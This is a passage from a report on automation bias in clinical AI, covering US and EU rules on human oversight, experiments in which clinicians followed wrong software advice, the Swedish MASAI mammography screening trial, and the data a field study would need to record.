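Despite this mixed record, regulators in the United States and Europe rely on clinicians to check software. In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must not analyse images or signals such as ECG traces. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that person "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

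The FDA's current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, was issued on January 29, 2026, and is not legally binding. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. The description of testing is of limited use for checking a single result. A doctor who knows that a sepsis score performed well in 10,000 patients still can't tell whether it is wrong about this one. A note that the program had not considered haemoglobin would be more useful to the doctor of the man bleeding into his abdomen.

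Software can meet the criteria if it lists treatment options, but normally not if it gives a specific instruction. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. Such software automates decision selection and offers a single answer, as did the design that misled people most in the military command experiment. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version argued that the agency was imposing conditions with no basis in the statute.

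The FDA does not extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. For example, it plans not to enforce the requirements for certain software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. According to the guidance, automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information.

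That is plausible, but clinicians who have enough time to check do not always do so. Lyell's students had no time limit, and many still did not check. Pathology experts in the tumour cell experiment switched from right to wrong equally often with and without a time limit, although their resulting estimates were further off under the limit. In the British antibiotic study, clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time. Software could therefore meet the FDA's criterion by making a review possible, even if few clinicians did one.

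Chatbots make independent review harder because a single reply can combine facts, a diagnosis and a plan. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes no change in policy. One of its two measures of risk is how independently the software acts, from supplying information to acting without supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). This scale resembles the stages of automation.

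Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies, rather than providers, responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. A doctor can compare one answer with a patient's chart, but can't measure how often a model is wrong across thousands of patients.

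Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Medical devices are in the second group, according to Software Improvement Group (2026).

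There is little evidence that knowing a tool can be wrong is enough to keep people from following its errors. Skitka told students that their aid could fail, Lyell told prescribers that alerts could be wrong, and Qazi's physicians had learned to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Many of them still followed wrong output. None of these experiments compared people who were warned with people who were not, so the warnings may have prevented some errors.

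Article 14 sets a stricter standard for certain biometric identification systems. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it. The article contains no such rule for a diagnosis or a drug dose. Requiring two doctors to verify every output would be impractical in most hospitals, and two people who see the AI's answer first could make the same mistake.

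The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to evaluate whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently. Such a test could give some clinicians wrong recommendations with all the supporting information, and have others judge the same cases without the software. If the clinicians with the software did substantially worse, the supporting information would not have enabled them to catch the software's errors.

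## Where the findings transfer poorly

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from experiments, and applying it to hospitals requires justification. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, medical students missed far more of the dangerous medicines when the software failed to warn about them than when it was off. To conclude that hospital doctors will do as badly when their own software fails to warn them, we have to assume that the doctors resemble the students, their work is similar, their software is similar and fails about as often, mistakes have similar consequences, and people behave the same way after months of use as in a single session.

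Each of these assumptions can fail independently. A failure makes the estimate less reliable but doesn't show whether the true effect is larger or smaller. For example, hospital doctors may miss fewer dangerous combinations because they know them by heart, but they may also miss more because they stopped looking things up after years of good alerts.

### Students and simulated control rooms

The engineering students Manzey studied supervised a life-support system that they had learned to run in a day, whereas an intensive care nurse has looked after hundreds of patients and may suspect a problem before seeing any results. The students could also prove that the aid's diagnosis was wrong by opening the right readings, but a doctor who doubts a sepsis score may find that every available test is ambiguous.

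Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that an obvious drawback of the 2014 meta-analysis was its lack of real operators in complex settings. The nuclear control room experiment used professionals, but the automation never failed.

Lyell's participants were closer to clinical practice, although few had any training in electronic prescribing. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found no predictable reduction in automation bias with experience that researchers could use to adjust the students' results. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from AI support than less experienced ones, but not in every study. Experience also seemed to protect Dratsch's radiologists from wrong advice, but not Taib's.

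### Cases without patients, colleagues or lawyers

Studies that use written cases may exaggerate automation bias, because the doctor can't ask the patient anything. If the researchers left out the detail that would expose the wrong advice, the doctor has no way to discover it. On a ward, a bleeding patient might mention that he feels faint whenever he sits up. But these studies may also understate the bias, because the doctor has only one patient to think about and no others waiting.

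Colleagues affect whether a clinician's error injures a patient. A pharmacist may stop a dangerous order that a doctor signed after seeing no alert. But the doctor may have read the order less carefully because a pharmacist would check it later, and the pharmacist may be using the same software.

Liability could push clinicians towards following a tool. If a radiologist dismisses an AI's mark and the patient turns out to have cancer, the record of that dismissal would look bad in court. Dismissing a mark in an experiment carries no such risk. Researchers have little evidence on how much these stakes matter. Agarwal and colleagues paid some radiologists for accuracy and saw no significant difference, but losing a bonus is much less serious than being sued.

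### The same behaviour at three error rates

Experimenters need enough wrong answers to analyse, so they usually make the tool much less accurate than a hospital would accept. In Goddard's study, the tool's advice was wrong in 30% of cases, and Qazi planted errors in half.

In the invented example from the opening section, clinicians answer 80% of cases correctly without a tool, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. If a proportion *p* of the advice is right, their overall accuracy with the tool is 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*).

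| Share of advice that is wrong | Overall accuracy | Change from unaided | Errors after wrong advice, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | −5 points | 200 |
| 30% | 81% | +1 point | 120 |
| 5% | 88.5% | +8.5 points | 20 |

The clinicians respond to each piece of advice the same way in all three rows, but a hospital would reject the tool if it saw only the result for a 50% error rate and buy it if it saw only the result for 5%. An experiment with many planted errors can show how clinicians respond to a wrong answer, but its overall accuracy figure applies only to a tool that is wrong as often as the one in the experiment.

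The 60% might not stay fixed, because clinicians who rarely see a tool fail have less reason to check it. Their accuracy with wrong advice may therefore fall as errors become rarer. If it fell to 20% when only 5% of the advice was wrong, overall accuracy would be 86.5%, still well above the unaided 80%. Even if clinicians followed every wrong answer, it would be 85.5%. Greater reliance could also lead them to accept more of the right advice. If their accuracy with right advice rose from 90% to 95%, overall accuracy would be about 91%, even with the fall to 20%.

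The objection has more force for patients about whom the tool gives wrong advice. If clinicians still decide correctly in 60% of these cases, the tool has lowered the patients' chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, and errors after wrong advice double from 20 to 40 per 1,000 cases overall. If clinicians decide correctly in only 20%, the chance has fallen by 60 points. If the cases with wrong advice include most of the heart attacks, an improvement in average accuracy does little to offset the harm.

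### Rare and first failures

There is some evidence that people rely more on automation as they use it. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people detected failures much less well when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, a difference that appeared after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring the automation was their only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions. The result therefore applies more naturally to a nurse who watches a pump while caring for several patients than to a pathologist examining one slide.

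In Manzey's second experiment, students were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if it was the first wrong one they had seen. An experiment with several planted errors may therefore underestimate how badly the first one misleads people, since participants can become warier as the session goes on. Reporting results for the first error separately would avoid this problem.

Slides published by the National Academies describe an extreme case in which failures are so rare (0.1%) that the typical user never sees one. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a doctor who has used it 500 times has a 61% chance of never having seen an error. An ordinary experiment with 20 cases per doctor could hardly study such a tool, because only about one doctor in 50 would see a wrong answer.

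Another problem is that the disease can be much rarer in practice than targets are in laboratory tasks. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four in 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, while people in a standard laboratory search task find a target in half the trials. *The message matters* cites laboratory experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer.

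*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a test of whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The researchers slipped extra cases into the normal workflow of a 14-radiologist practice, which raised the proportion of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Six of them also read a set of cases in the laboratory, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, but the two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

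Taib's readers judged 60 mammograms, 14 of which showed cancers that the AI had missed. Readers who know that an experiment contains many cancers may search an unmarked image more suspiciously than they would at work. They may also do better without AI in the experiment than at work, so the harm from a missing mark could be larger or smaller in the clinic.

### How the MASAI trial can agree with the experiments

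The Swedish MASAI trial tested radiologists' use of AI in routine breast screening. An AI program gave each woman's mammograms a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

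| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target of ruling out a 20% increase but did not establish a reduction. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

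Cancers that the AI misses are rare in screening, which may explain why these results differ from those of Taib's experiment, in which readers' sensitivity to such cancers fell from 71% to 39%. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covers the first 80,000 women in the trial. Of the 244 cancers found with AI, 208 (85%) had the top score. If that share held for the whole trial, about 50 of the 338 cancers found with AI had a lower score. Even if all 82 interval cancers also had a lower score, fewer than three in 1,000 women had a known cancer that the AI had placed outside its top group. In Taib's experiment, 233 in 1,000 mammograms showed a cancer the AI had missed.

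A modest benefit on the cancers the AI flags can outweigh the harm on those it misses. Suppose that 100 women have cancers visible on their mammograms, and the AI flags 85 and misses 15. If readers' sensitivity to the missed cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment, they overlook about five more of them. Catching about five more of the 85 flagged cancers would offset that loss.

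Looking at each image before switching on the AI's marks may also have protected the Swedish radiologists. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested that order in a laboratory search task with rare targets. People who searched first missed fewer targets overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. Any protection was incomplete in Sweden, because the Swedish radiologists could see the AI's score from the beginning.

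The radiologists were also willing to overrule the AI. It labelled 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers had told the radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The radiologists recalled 38.9% of them. It is unclear how many of their rejections were right, because the researchers confirmed cancers by biopsy or surgery, and a woman who was not recalled had neither unless her cancer came to light later.

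### What MASAI leaves open

Lång and colleagues designed the trial to use the AI's influence on radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. The false positive rate was the same in both groups, so they concluded that the AI did not seem to have introduced a harmful automation bias.

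The false-positive rate measures how often healthy women are recalled, so it does not include cancers that radiologists overlooked because the score was low. The average could also hide opposite changes, with fewer needless recalls at low scores and more at high ones.

The trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, so it is useful for choosing between them but is a poor test of how the AI affected any one radiologist. Most women in the AI group had a reassuring score and one reader instead of two. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. If radiologists missed additional cancers at low scores, the trial's overall results can't show whether the score misled them or a second reader would have caught those cancers.

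Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is running the same AI on the control group's images to compare how radiologists did on low-scoring and high-scoring examinations with and without the score in view. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused illness. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Lång called the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure" of mortality. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, is less reassuring on its own because overdiagnosed cancers raise it. The AI and control groups each had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is a good sign because these cancers are among the most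 likely to be overdiagnosed.

Sixteen radiologists at one Swedish centre read all the trial's mammograms, and most had more than five years' screening experience. Radiologists in the United States do not routinely read mammograms twice, as a radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) pointed out. An American clinic would therefore be adding AI to a single reading, and the trial did not compare single readings with and without AI.

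### From one session to several months

Most experiments end within a day, before people get used to the tool. Clinicians at Penda Health largely ignored their new tool's warnings in the first weeks, so a short experiment there would have shown under-reliance and missed what happened after the clinics coached them. The radiologists using AI to look for pulmonary embolism also rejected far fewer of its positive findings by the second year.

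The effect of AI may also have changed during MASAI. The AI group's advantage in cancer detection was 20% in the first analysis and 29% in the full trial. Subtracting the early figures from the final ones gives about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it among the last 26,000 or so women, an advantage of 57%. The numbers are small, so chance could explain the increase. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more, because they saw the results of further tests on the women they recalled.

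Growing trust may have been useful here, but the feedback radiologists get is one-sided. They soon learn whether a woman they recalled because of a high score has cancer, but they may not learn of a cancer missed after a low score until two years later, if ever. They could therefore come to trust low scores without much chance to find out when those scores were wrong. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance and more harmful automation bias over time. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, so radiologists will soon have used it for much longer than the trial's 20 months.

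### When there is no biopsy

Mammography suits this research unusually well because a biopsy can generally settle whether a suspicious area is cancer. Suppose instead that a psychiatrist admits a patient to hospital after a program rates the patient's risk of suicide as high. If the patient survives, nobody can tell whether the admission was necessary. Researchers could ask a panel of psychiatrists for the right answer, but they would probably drop the cases on which the panel disagreed, as the trauma researchers did.

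It is hard to say how automation bias would differ in psychiatry. Psychiatrists are used to disagreement and may treat the program as one more opinion, but they also get little feedback that would reveal a bad program.

*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that AI has improved clinicians' performance in well-defined detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnostic reasoning. The evidence on reasoning comes only from the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model scored 92% on its own. The difference between detection and reasoning suggests that the benefits seen in screening may not carry over to other work. It doesn't show what happens in specialties where cases have no right answer, because the trial's graders had a marking scheme.

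### Tools that change faster than trials

The first women entered MASAI in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. By then the AI program had a newer version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two versions on past Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave its top score to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%.

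The update halved the share of screen-detected cancers with a lower score, from 12.9% to 6.5%, but did not flag more of the cancers that radiologists had missed. Radiologists using the newer version will see it fail less often on cancers they can recognise, which may increase their trust in it. That extra trust would be misplaced for the cancers they find hardest to see, because the program has not improved on those.

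Language models change even faster. Qazi's first trial used GPT-4o in the summer of 2025, and the next used ChatGPT-5.1. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems in general improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

Accuracy figures for models from 2023 to 2025 will go out of date first, along with estimates of whether doctors do better with those models than without them. Findings about how doctors respond to a plausible wrong answer may last longer, since residents with ECG printouts in 2003 and radiologists with AI suggestions 20 years later both made errors that matched the machine's. But a better model may make different mistakes. Qazi planted errors that a trained doctor could recognise. If newer models have stopped making such errors, the ones that remain will be harder to catch, and an experiment with planted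 errors will underestimate how often doctors miss them.

### Why studies of different stages can't simply be compared

It is tempting to line up experiments on tools at each stage and see where wrong output does most damage. The trouble is that the experiments differ in almost everything else:

| Experiment | Stage | Participants | How often the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell's prescribing alerts | Mainly information acquisition | Medical students | Half of the cases it checked |
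| Dratsch's mammogram categories | Information analysis | Radiologists | 24% of the mammograms |
| Mastrianni's trauma recommendations | Decision selection | Surgeons, physicians and other providers | 25% of the recommendations |
| Manzey's self-stopping drill | Action implementation | Medical students and new doctors | Never |

Differences in expertise can be mistaken for effects of the stage of automation. For example, wrong output might lower accuracy by 30 percentage points among students and 10 among specialists, regardless of the stage. If researchers test alerts on students and treatment recommendations on specialists, the later stage will look 20 points safer. Swapping the groups would make it look 20 points more harmful, which would seem to confirm the lumberjack effect.

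The accuracy of the tools studied can make comparisons between them misleading. Participants who see a tool fail in half of their cases may become suspicious of it, so an unreliable alert could appear to cause less automation bias than a reliable recommendation. The task matters too, because some errors are easier to check than others.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the stage of automation only if the same kinds of people judge the same cases with equally accurate tools. More studies will not help if they keep testing recommendations on specialists and alerts on students. Manzey's comparison of three life-support aids came close to meeting these conditions, as did Adam's comparison of flags and recommendations, although the flags and recommendations also differed in wording and in how much information they gave.

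### What a field study has to record

Hospitals' computer systems already log a great deal, but the usual measure, how often clinicians agree with a tool, can't distinguish automation bias from sensible reliance. To detect the bias in practice, researchers would need to record:

- what the tool displayed, which version produced it, and when the clinician saw it
- what the clinician thought beforehand, or what comparable clinicians decided without the tool
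- which other evidence the clinician looked at
- the final decision, and whether a colleague changed it
- the right answer from an independent source, including for a sample of cases in which the clinician and the tool agreed
- how long the clinician had used the tool, and how many of its errors they had seen

When a clinician follows a tool's wrong answer, the two agree, so a hospital that reviews only cases where they disagreed will miss the error in that review.

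ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, recorded several of these things. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as an independent third reader. If any of the three flagged a woman's images, radiologists discussed whether to recall her, with the AI's result available. The researchers therefore knew each radiologist's initial judgment before the AI could influence it.

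AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that in those discussions, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. For every 1,000 women flagged, that is 46 recalls and about ten cancers for the AI, compared with 142 recalls and about five cancers for a single radiologist.

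The radiologists seem to have given the AI's flags too little weight, but they may have rightly dismissed all but the few that deserved a recall. The researchers planned to follow the women for interval cancers to find out.

Even a study that records everything may include too few AI errors to measure their effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting whether AI lowers radiologists' sensitivity from 70% to 60% on the cancers it misses, researchers would need about 350 such cancers in each group. If two women in 1,000 have such a cancer, each group would need about 175,000 women, more than three times as many as each group in MASAI.

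Inserting test cases would be quicker, because researchers would already know the diagnoses and would not have to wait two years for interval cancers. They could take old mammograms with confirmed cancers that the AI had missed, add a few to radiologists' normal work, and randomly assign each one to appear with or without the AI's output. The earlier experiment with inserted cases shows that radiologists can read them without recognising them as tests. Researchers would have to keep the test cases rare enough that radiologists did not start to expect them, and make sure that nobody recalled the women whose old mammograms were used.
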